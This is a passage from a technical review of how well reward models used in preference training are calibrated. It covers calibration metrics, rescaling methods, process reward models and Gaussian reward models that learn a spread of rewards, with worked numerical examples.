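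Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, reject ECE for tasks on which people disagree because it uses only the probability of the most likely label. This objection matters when there are ten classes, but not when a reward model compares two answers, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Measuring a reward model's calibration still requires choosing which label to compare its probability with.

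Benchmarks with verified answers test whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. JudgeBench, for example, has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On such a benchmark, a reward model that has learned how raters vote can look underconfident. If 80% of raters pick the correct answer on every question, the model may give that answer a probability of 80% each time, which results in an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0.20.

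To test agreement with raters, an evaluator needs several votes on each pair. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) measure the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of raters who prefer one response to the other. They prove that with n raters per pair, even a perfect predictor has an expected squared error of q(1 − q)/n on a pair whose true share is q. At q = 0.7, this error is 0.0525 with four raters, equivalent to a gap of 23 percentage points, compared with about 5 points with 100 raters. Two of the datasets they use, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, average 3.5 and 4 raters per pair.

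This added error is the same for every model, so it does not bias comparisons between models, even with a single vote per pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that strictly proper scores recover the true share in expectation even from single labels, so an evaluator can use the Brier score on single votes to find which of two models is closer to the raters. To find out how close a model is, the evaluator has to subtract the added error, and estimating that error takes at least two votes on each pair. If s is the observed share among n votes, then s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the added error.

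Because human votes are scarce, *Judging with Confidence* used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce ten labels for each of its 1,000 test prompts. A good score on this test shows agreement with Gemini, whose labels may not match human judgments. When Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel synthetic images of ambiguous digits, the most common human label differed from the model-generated one for about a third of the images. Labeling digits is very different from judging essays, but nothing suggests that a model would imitate human disagreement better on essays.

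An easier check is to measure how often raters agree with each other. In the two invented test sets above, two random raters agree on 82% of pairs in the first (0.9² + 0.1²) and on all of them in the second, so agreement distinguishes the two sets where ECE could not. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) ran this check on an AI judge built on the model gpt-6-luna, with the paper's own authors as raters. When the judge gave an answer a probability of 80% or more, the raters chose that answer 81% of the time. At the judge's maximum of 90%, the raters agreed with each other in 82% of comparisons, as expected from a real 90–10 split. On the comparisons where the judge was least confident, they agreed in 55%, against a predicted 52%. The judge's probabilities therefore seem to describe how people split, at least for this small group.

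### More than two answers

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, gives most prompts four answers, one of them correct. A pairwise probability is not enough here, so the evaluator needs a model of choices from larger sets. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by filling a ranking from the top. Each answer has a chance of coming first in proportion to e^r, where r is its reward, then the remaining answers compete for second place in the same way, and so on. The top-1 probability of answer i is therefore

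P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

Applying a softmax to rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With only two answers, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

Thies and colleagues measure top-1 calibration by pooling the four probabilities from every prompt into ten equal bins and comparing each bin's average probability with its share of correct answers. The result is on a different scale from a pairwise ECE. Suppose a model gives its top answer 97% and each other answer 1%, and the top answer is correct 85% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the rest. The gaps are 12 points for the top answer and 4 for each of the others, which average to a pooled ECE of 0.06. The same 12-point overconfidence on pairs gives an ECE of 0.12 when each pair is counted in both orders.

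Calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on larger sets. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items in which all six orders are equally likely, but a model gives 1/3 to the order A, B, C, 1/3 to C, B, A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is 50%, which is correct. For example, the probabilities of the orders with A ahead of B add up to 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2. But the model gives two of the orders twice their true probability, and it gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first when the true chance is 1/3.

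A reward model with single scores could not make this mistake, because equal scores for three answers under Plackett–Luce always make all six orders equally likely. It can, however, make the opposite mistake. In the previous section's example, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Equal scores are calibrated on every pair in that population, but they give B a one-in-three chance of being somebody's first choice, even though nobody ranks it first.

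Thies and colleagues prove a hierarchy of such conditions. A model that is calibrated over full rankings is also calibrated on every smaller subset and on the top places. Calibration on subsets and calibration on the top places don't imply each other, and neither implies full calibration. Thies and colleagues suggest testing pairs first, since a model with an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs will also be miscalibrated on longer rankings. ECE also becomes less useful as rankings grow. Five answers have 120 possible orders, most with a probability near zero, so the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are small even when the model is poor.

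### Reward models that output intervals

Some reward models give each answer an interval in which its true reward should lie, to show the model's uncertainty about it. *RewardUQ* turns these intervals into bounds on the probability that the first of two answers is preferred. The upper bound uses the highest reward in the first answer's interval and the lowest in the second's, and the lower bound does the reverse.

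If the two rewards are 2.10 and 1.25, each with an uncertainty of ±0.3, the margin lies between 0.25 and 1.45 and the preference probability between 56% and 81%. *RewardUQ* counts this prediction as confident because the two reward intervals do not overlap. If the uncertainty is ±0.5, the intervals overlap, the probability ranges from 46% to 86%, and the prediction counts as unconfident. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs for which the prediction is confident and ranks the chosen answer first, and the confident-false rate is the share for which it is confident and wrong.

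Bounds need a separate calibration measure, the expected bound calibration error. It groups upper bounds into bins and penalises a bin only if raters chose the answer more often than the bin's average upper bound. If that average is 81%, an observed frequency of 86% contributes a gap of 0.05, and a frequency of 75% contributes nothing. Lower bounds don't need their own measure because each pair is counted in both orders, and an upper bound of 81% for one answer is a lower bound of 19% for the other. A model can get a perfect score by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%, so the measure is only useful alongside the confident-true rate.

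To compare models with one number, *RewardUQ* defines a ranking score:

RS_α = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong rankings, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them. At α = 0 the score is the share of right rankings that are confident minus the share of wrong rankings that are confident. At α = 1 it is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate. *RewardUQ* illustrates the two extremes with sets of counts for 110 pairs, three of which appear here:

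| Model | Confident and right | Unconfident and right | Confident and wrong | Unconfident and wrong | Ranking accuracy | RS at α = 0 | RS at α = 0.2 | RS at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 91% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The paper describes limitations at both extremes of α. At α = 0, A and B get the same score although B is confident far more often, and overall accuracy doesn't affect the score. At α = 1, A and C get the same score because it doesn't depend on whether the unconfident rankings are right. If a model reports no uncertainty, the score at α = 1 is a rescaled ranking accuracy.

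*RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise. That value separates all three models, but it puts C first, even though C ranks fewer than half the pairs correctly. C's counts are extreme, and the score does reward something useful, since nearly all of C's errors come with a warning. Still, the ranking score is safe to use only alongside plain accuracy. It also doesn't measure calibration, and when choosing training settings *RewardUQ* first applied upper limits of 0.05 on ECE and 0.01 on the bound error.

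### Whether uncertainty points to errors

A developer who wants to discard doubtful rewards needs the uncertainty to be higher where the model is wrong. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than every right one.

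The AUROC for the ten-pair table is 0.38 when a lower probability for the favourite counts as higher uncertainty. The model was more confident when wrong than when right, so a developer who discarded its least confident rankings would mostly discard correct ones. Like ranking accuracy, AUROC depends only on order, so rescaling the uncertainties does not change it.

A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. In *CALIBER* (2026), a study of language models' confidence in their own answers, some rival methods predicted failures slightly better than the paper's own method but had a higher calibration error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found a similar split in a group of reward models trained to disagree where data are scarce. The group's average predictions were well calibrated, but the models' disagreement was only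 weakly correlated with error.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a more direct test. It measures the error on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and compares it with the error on a random half. A developer would use the uncertainty in a similar way, but the result depends on the fraction of answers kept.

### Calibrated on which data?

Every calibration measurement in this section depends on both the model and the test set. The reward model from the first section gave a probability of 70% on both coding and poetry pairs, while raters agreed with it on 80% of coding pairs and 60% of poetry pairs. Its ECE is zero on an even mix of the two. On a test set that is 90% code, raters agree with the same model 78% of the time, so its ECE is 0.08.

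*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varied the prompts and the answers separately, and recorded accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for each combination. On familiar prompts and answers, its reward model had an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 14.5%. This ECE is a baseline for judging the effect of a distribution shift, and it shows that a model can be poorly calibrated even without one.

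A reward model's calibration depends on which language model writes the answers. This is clearest for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution rather than the finished answer. Park and colleagues interpret the score for a step as the chance that a language model continuing from it will reach the correct answer. If a strong model would finish a half-written proof correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 40%, no single score can be calibrated for both. Park and colleagues found that existing process reward models tend to overestimate success, especially for weaker language models and for harder, unfamiliar problems. Ordinary reward models have the same problem when a policy is being trained, because the policy's answers change during training while the test set stays fixed.

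## How well calibrated are single-score reward models in practice?

A reward model is most likely to be well calibrated on comparisons from the same source as its training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this case at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues normally held out 5% of the data for testing, but they held out 35%, or about 49,000 comparisons, to measure calibration more precisely.

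Bai and colleagues then grouped the test pairs by margin and compared the share that the reward model ranked correctly with the logistic function of the margin. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning that they were right a little more often than their margins implied. The paper plots these results but gives no ECE, so they are hard to compare with later ones. The 2023 baseline analysis described in the previous section found an ECE of 14.5% on familiar data, so good calibration on such data isn't automatic. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass through the data, which may have helped calibration by keeping the margins from growing too large.

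Bai and colleagues limit their conclusion to answers like those in the training data and to scores within the range they tested. They dropped the comparisons where crowdworkers recorded the weakest level of preference, so the model was calibrated for fairly clear preferences, and its margins would probably be too large for near-ties. It was also calibrated for these particular crowdworkers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

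On a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that fell outside those limits, the reward models ranked 86% of pairs correctly, but the largest model made three errors with high confidence. In all three, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologises for not knowing, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors, such as the wrong number of electoral votes needed to win. The reward models scored the second reply much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, whereas the training data contained only answers written by language models.

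### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues studied a much wider set of models, measuring the top-1 ECE described in the previous section for every reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. Calibration error correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, but even that correlation was imperfect, so some models rank higher on one measure than on the other.

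The correlation also varied by subject. It was strongest for safety and for "focus", which tests whether a reward model detects off-topic answers. It was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, where a program can check whether an answer meets a constraint. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers can be more or less safe or relevant, so a model's confidence can follow the answer's quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong. They did not test this explanation.

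Part of the correlation between accuracy and calibration error is arithmetic. Suppose two reward models both give their top answers an average probability of 90%, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, so the more accurate model has the lower calibration error, even if its probabilities are no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a reward model's probabilities are informative.

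The appendix gives the probability of each answer as its reward divided by the sum of the four rewards. Bradley–Terry rewards can be negative, so this formula gives valid probabilities only if "reward" there means the exponential of the model's output. If the calculation used the raw outputs, the reported errors would not apply to the probabilities the models were trained to predict.

### Repairing the scale after training

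Developers can often correct an overconfident reward model without retraining it, by collecting some new labelled comparisons and fitting a function that converts the margin between two responses' scores into a better-calibrated probability. Three methods are common for fitting this function.

Temperature scaling, described earlier, divides every margin m by one constant T. Platt scaling uses σ(a·m + b). Reversing the order of the answers in a preference pair changes m to −m and must change a probability of 70% to 30%, so b should be zero. Platt scaling is then the same as temperature scaling, with a = 1/T. A nonzero b is useful when the developer wants a probability for a single answer, because the zero point of the scale then matters.

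Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of raters choosing the higher-scored response never falls as the margin rises. Suppose we sort the test pairs by margin into four equal groups, from smallest to largest, and raters chose the higher-scored response in 55%, 72%, 66% and 85% of pairs. The middle two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 69%. This can correct a curve that is not logistic, but it needs more labels, because with few labels the steps mostly reflect chance.

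Fitting a single parameter can make a large difference to calibration. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) studied eight language models used as judges. The difference between a judge's scores for two answers plays the same role as a reward model's margin, although the judges are not trained reward models. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders and graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. Kargi and Salinas averaged the score differences and fitted one multiplier to human votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties.

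For the judge Qwen3-32B, applying the logistic function directly to the score difference gave an ECE of 0.14. Multiplying the difference by the fitted value of 0.50 first reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered the predicted chance that people would prefer an answer with a two-point lead from 88% to 73%. The fitted multipliers for all eight judges were between 0.36 and 0.60, so the unscaled differences gave overconfident predictions in every case. Qwen3-32B had the lowest ECE of the eight, so 0.03 is not a typical result. The original 0.14 is only weak evidence against the judge, because there is no reason for one point on a ten-point grading scale to equal one unit of log-odds.

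Kargi and Salinas also showed that the scale can matter even when the order is already good. They used the judges' verdicts to compute Elo ratings, where the gap between two language models' ratings implies how often one beats the other. Replacing wins and losses with the fitted probabilities reduced the average error against ratings from human votes from 45.9 to 17.9 points, but hardly changed the order of the language models.

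In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and applied Platt scaling to it. Another language model read how each user reacted and sorted most of the reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward is the expected level, a number between 1 and 4. The margin between two rewards is at most 3 and was not trained as a log-odds, so it needs some conversion before it can serve as a preference probability.

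Peng and colleagues fitted the two parameters on half of the medium-difficulty pairs in the benchmark RM-Bench and tested on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. The comparison implies that ArmoRM received the same fit. If so, its remaining error probably arises because its accuracy does not rise with the margin along a logistic curve, since the fit would have corrected a wrong overall scale. WildReward was also more accurate when its margins were larger. Its two versions ranked 77% and 78.4% of all pairs correctly, but accuracy was 87% on the roughly half of pairs with margins above 0.2.

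The test conditions were favourable because the pairs used for fitting and testing came from the same benchmark. WildReward's margins contain enough information to give good probabilities on RM-Bench, but the same two parameters may not work on other data.

### Reading one reward as a probability

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, was poorly calibrated. One of their benchmarks, PPE, contains language models' answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. They applied the logistic function to each answer's reward and treated the result as the probability that the answer was correct. These probabilities averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

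The Bradley–Terry model does not support this reading. The logistic function of a single reward is the chance of beating an imaginary answer with a reward of zero, and the training data do not determine where zero lies. If every answer in a test scored 2.2, this reading would give each a 90% chance of being correct. Subtracting 2.3 from every reward would lower that to about 47% without changing any preference probability. The figure of 0.455 is therefore a reason not to use raw rewards this way, but it does not show that Skywork's margins are overconfident.

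Agnihotri and Kapoor went on to a fairer comparison. They split each of four benchmarks in half 20 times, used 100 labelled items from one half to fit each model's probabilities, and measured the Brier score on the other half. Skywork had two rivals. One was FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter model that chooses among given options and outputs a probability for each. The other was a judge built on the same underlying language model, using its ordinary next-word probabilities for the options. Lower scores are better:

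| Benchmark | Question | FxAI-DM | Next-word judge | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | Is this answer correct? | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct? | 0.297 | 0.373 | 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | Which answer is better? | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.079 |
| RewardBench 2 | Which answer is best? | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.153 |

The scores in the last three rows are on a different scale from the score in the first row. They are consistent with the log losses in the same paper only if the squared errors are summed over all the options, so a 50% guess on a pair would score 0.50 instead of 0.25.

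Skywork had the best score on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 in all 20 splits, even though it has less than a third as many parameters as FxAI-DM. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built FxAI-DM, so they had an interest in FxAI-DM winning. That makes Skywork's two wins more convincing than its two losses. It lost on the benchmarks that test whether an answer is objectively correct, and Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that its training was closer to RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

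After the fit, ECE differed little between the three models, ranging from 0.022 to 0.073 across all benchmarks. Their Brier scores differed mostly because some models separated good answers from bad ones better than others. On RM-Bench, Skywork ranked 95.1% of the items correctly and FxAI-DM 89.1%. More labels would not have changed much on that benchmark, since Skywork's Brier score was 0.078 after 1,600 labels.

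The margin between two scores from a single-score reward model is often a good indicator of how likely the ranking is to be right, but the scale of these margins is unreliable. A modest number of labels can usually correct the scale for one kind of data. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that single-score reward models are badly calibrated.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

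Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, as temperature scaling does. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two answers. In the Skywork results on PPE, recalibrating with a hundred labels cut the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073, but a randomly chosen correct answer still had only about a 71% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

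Some of that weakness may come from comparing answers to different questions. Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt, and a single pair of parameters for the whole benchmark cannot remove thousands of them. Peng and colleagues found that WildReward, which was trained on a common scale of satisfaction, was much better than several Bradley–Terry models at separating well-received answers from badly received ones across 948 conversations. However, WildReward had an advantage because the test labels came from the same kind of automatic sorting as its training labels.

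Rescaling also gives equal confidence to pairs with equal margins, so it cannot distinguish cases like the timetable, presentation and Swahili pairs described earlier. *RewardUQ* puts methods that use only the margin in a separate group because they measure uncertainty about the preference but not about the reward itself.

A fit can make calibration worse on other data. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted FxAI-DM and the next-word judge on mathematical answers and then tested them on four other subjects. The fit lowered FxAI-DM's ECE on all four but raised the judge's, which went from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. After this fit, FxAI-DM's ECE on code was still 0.142, and a new fit on 100 code answers lowered it to 0.090. They did not run this test on Skywork, but nothing about a single-score model would prevent the same problem. Kargi and Salinas also advise repeating the fit before relying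 on it for new prompts or new language models.

### Process reward models

A process reward model's score for a step can be read as the chance that a language model will reach the correct answer from that step. An evaluator can test this directly by having the language model continue from the step many times and comparing the score with the fraction of attempts that succeed.

Park and colleagues did this for six language models on two sets of mathematics problems. MATH500 resembles the data behind the process reward model they tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and AIME is a much harder competition. The table gives three of the language models, with the ECE before and after the correction described below:

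| Language model | MATH500: correct on one attempt | ECE before | ECE after | AIME: correct on one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. Park and colleagues emphasise that on MATH500 it was largest for the weakest language model, Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME, the ECE was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems of the six models, possibly because its reasoning looks convincing even when it will not reach the right answer. But when Park and colleagues weighted every bin equally, regardless of how many predictions it held, Llama-3.2-1B again had the largest error.

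When a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample, this kind of overconfidence leads to too few samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a probability C of at least one success takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts. If the score puts p at 0.5, a 99% chance appears to take seven attempts. If the true p is 0.1, it takes 44, and seven attempts give only a 52% chance.

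When Park and colleagues sampled 64 solutions from Llama-3.2-1B for each MATH500 problem and kept the one with the highest reward-model score, accuracy was 47.6%. When they used the original scores to choose the number of samples, they drew about one per problem on average, and accuracy fell to 22.8%. With corrected scores, they drew about 41 and accuracy was 46.2%. The corrected version used a deliberately low estimate of the chance of success, so some of this gain came from caution rather than better calibration.

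To correct the scores, Park and colleagues sampled solutions to 500 training problems and estimated the chance of success from each step by generating further continuations. They then used quantile regression, replacing the last layer of the process reward model with one that predicts several quantiles of this chance, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so it is lowest when the true chance lies below the prediction in 10% of cases. The middle prediction serves as the corrected score, and the low one as a cautious estimate.

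Unlike rescaling, this correction can assign different scores to two steps that had the same original score, because the new layer uses the model's internal features of the problem and the partial solution. Park and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed success rate in its bin. These simpler methods often helped for weak language models such as Llama-3.2-1B, where the original scores overestimated the chances of success fairly uniformly. They usually failed on AIME, where quantile regression did much better.

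The improvement is less uniform than it appears from the lowest ECE values. Llama-3.2-1B almost never solves an AIME problem, so a model that always predicted zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. On MATH500, the correction lowered the ECE for Qwen-2.5-7B only from 0.098 to 0.086, but with equally weighted bins the error rose from 0.098 to 0.123.

More recent work separates two causes of the overestimation. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error as

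r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

where r is the score, q₁ is the chance of success for the language model that produced the training labels, and q₂ is the chance for the language model now in use. If the score is 0.85 and the two chances are 0.80 and 0.50, the total error is 0.35. Only 0.05 of it is a failure to learn the training labels. The other 0.30 arises because a weaker language model is now finishing the solutions.

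They tested this with a process reward model for problems that include images. On new problems from a familiar source, with the original language model, the errors varied but centred on zero. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset held out of training. When a weaker language model continued the solutions, the errors shifted towards overestimation, even on problems from the familiar source and more so on unfamiliar ones. Park and colleagues correct for the mismatch between language models by using continuations from the language model in use, so each new language model needs a new set.

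## How does a distributional reward model learn a spread of rewards?

A rescaled single-score reward model gives the same probability to every pair of answers with the same margin. A distributional reward model can give such pairs different probabilities, because it learns a spread for each answer as well as a typical reward. The training data contain no correct values for either, so the model has to learn both from raters' choices, or from ratings where a dataset includes them.

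### The Gaussian case

In the most common design, the network outputs a mean reward μ and a variance s² for each answer, which define a normal distribution over its reward. The probability that the first answer is preferred to the second is the average of σ(R₁ − R₂), with R₁ and R₂ drawn from the two answers' distributions.

If the two rewards vary independently, their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². The double average then becomes a single one:

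P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ∫ σ(z) · N(z; μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂²) dz

This integral has no simple formula. Sun and colleagues use this likelihood in their probabilistic uncertain reward model (PURM) and estimate the integral by sampling. They draw a standard normal number ε, set z = (μ₁ − μ₂) + ε·√(s₁² + s₂²), and average σ(z) over many draws. Each sample is a smooth function of the network's outputs, so gradient descent can adjust the means and variances together. For hand calculation, a close approximation is σ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(s₁² + s₂²)/8) ).

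If two answers have mean rewards that differ by 2 and no variance, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 88%. If each answer instead has a variance of 4, the variances sum to 8. The difference in means is then divided by √(1 + π × 8/8), or about 2.04, and the probability falls to about 73%.

The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. In this example, raising the summed variance from 0 to 8 increases the loss from 0.13 to 0.32 when the rater chooses the answer the model favours, and reduces it from 2.13 to 1.30 when the rater chooses the other answer. At this gap, the wider spread therefore lowers the average loss if raters choose the other answer in more than about 19% of similar pairs.

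Training narrows the spread on pairs that the model ranks as the rater did and widens it on pairs that it ranks the other way. Sun and colleagues regard this as a natural way for uncertainty to emerge. But a network that has memorised its training pairs ranks all of them as the raters did, so the loss then pushes every spread towards zero. Overfitting can therefore remove the spread in the same way that it inflates the margins of a single-score model.

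Other Gaussian reward models use an older likelihood, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. It assumes that the rater prefers whichever answer has the higher draw:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, the formula gives 76%. The logistic version gives a slightly lower figure because it adds the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model to the spread of the rewards.

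### Why one pair cannot separate the mean from the variance

A gap of about 1 with no variance also gives 73%, so a developer can't distinguish the two explanations by collecting more votes on this pair. Nor can the developer use the votes to tell how the variance is split between the two answers, since variances of 4 and 4 give the same probability as 7.9 and 0.1. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, their work on reward models for images and videos, that a single comparison constrains only the sum of the two variances.

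The problem remains even with unlimited comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that every preference probability in Thurstone's model stays the same if you add the same constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Adding a constant also leaves the probabilities unchanged in a Bradley–Terry model. In the logistic version, the multiplication does change the probabilities, but often only slightly. Doubling the means and standard deviations in the example moves the probability from 73% to 75%.

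Repeated votes also help because they show that, for example, 73% of voters prefer one response, rather than 100%, so memorising the pair no longer drives the spread to zero. But a small gap between the mean rewards with no spread fits a 73% vote share as well as a large gap with a wide spread.

Comparing an answer with several others can separate the two explanations. Suppose answer P has a mean of 1 and no spread, while answer Q has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. Against an answer with a fixed reward of 0, raters prefer each 73% of the time. Against an answer with a fixed reward of 4, they prefer P only 5% of the time but Q 27% of the time. A wide spread makes the preference probability change more slowly as the competing answer improves.

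In most preference datasets, though, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the model can learn an answer's spread only by generalising from similar answers. It can do this because the same final layer computes every variance. If raters' choices about blunt replies are hard to predict across many prompts, the model can learn to give blunt replies a wide spread. Li and colleagues make the same point, and add that a model can also raise the variance on pairs it ranks wrongly instead of correcting the ranking. To counter this, they penalise the logarithm of the variance, and add a penalty for pairs where the chosen answer's mean is not far enough above the rejected answer's.

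### What absolute ratings add

Fang and colleagues solve the identification problem with two extra labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If an answer exceeds them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and μ = τ₁ + s·Φ⁻¹(q₁)

For example, let the thresholds be −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, the two inverse values are 1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. If 98% find it acceptable instead, the first inverse value is about 2. The mean is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.

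Training minimises the sum of a comparison loss and a weighted loss on the threshold labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimation error depends mainly on the smaller of the two datasets, so many comparisons can't make up for very few threshold labels. In their experiments, halving the number of threshold labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

A Gaussian model trained without threshold labels produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations, so its spread added little information to its mean. Adding the threshold labels weakened this correlation.

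Most public preference datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them. They scored each answer with an existing reward model or an AI judge, then split the scores into three groups at two quantiles. Each answer gets only one label, which doesn't record disagreement among people. The spread the model learns probably reflects, in part, how hard that label is to predict from the text.

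### What the assumption of independent rewards hides

The variance of the difference between two rewards equals s₁² + s₂² only if the rewards vary independently. For example, two replies to the user panicking about a presentation might be equally blunt, but one contains several spelling mistakes. Raters disagree about bluntness, so each reply's reward has a variance of 4. The correctly spelt reply has a mean reward 2 higher, and a Gaussian reward model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it.

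But a rater who dislikes bluntness marks both replies down by the same amount. The difference between the rewards then doesn't vary at all, and the right prediction is 88%. The full formula for the variance of a difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2·cov(R₁, R₂)

and here the covariance is 4, which brings the total to zero. A model that leaves out the covariance can reach 88% only by shrinking the spreads or exaggerating the gap between the means. If it shrinks the spreads, it understates how much people disagree about bluntness. When raters who like one answer tend to dislike the other, the covariance is negative and the error runs the other way.

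More comparisons would not fix this. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that with three or more alternatives, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and each alternative in a pair is preferred half the time, whatever the covariances.

They also prove that asking raters for the best of three alternatives is enough to recover the covariances, up to the usual shift and scale. Suppose a blunt reply, a near copy of it and a sympathetic reply all have equal mean rewards. The sympathetic reply is the best of the three for half the raters if the rewards of the two blunt replies rise and fall together, but for only a third if all three rewards vary independently and equally. A reward model trained on separate pairs does not capture this difference,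 even if the pairs came from longer rankings.

### Learning the spread from ratings

The designs of 2024 relied heavily on ratings. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained URM on HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers rated for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. URM takes a prompt and one answer, and an added layer outputs a mean and the logarithm of a standard deviation for each attribute. A weighted sum then combines the attribute scores into one reward. Because the rating scale fixes both the zero point and the unit, the mean and the spread can be identified separately.

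Lou and colleagues tried two losses for each attribute. Apart from a constant, they are

likelihood loss = log s + (rating − μ)² / (2s²)

sampled squared error = (μ + s·ε − rating)²

where ε is a standard normal draw. These losses treat the spread very differently. Suppose four answers that the model can't tell apart have ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 3. The likelihood loss is lowest at a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which describes the ratings correctly. The average of the sampled squared error at that mean is 1 + s², which is lowest when the standard deviation is zero.

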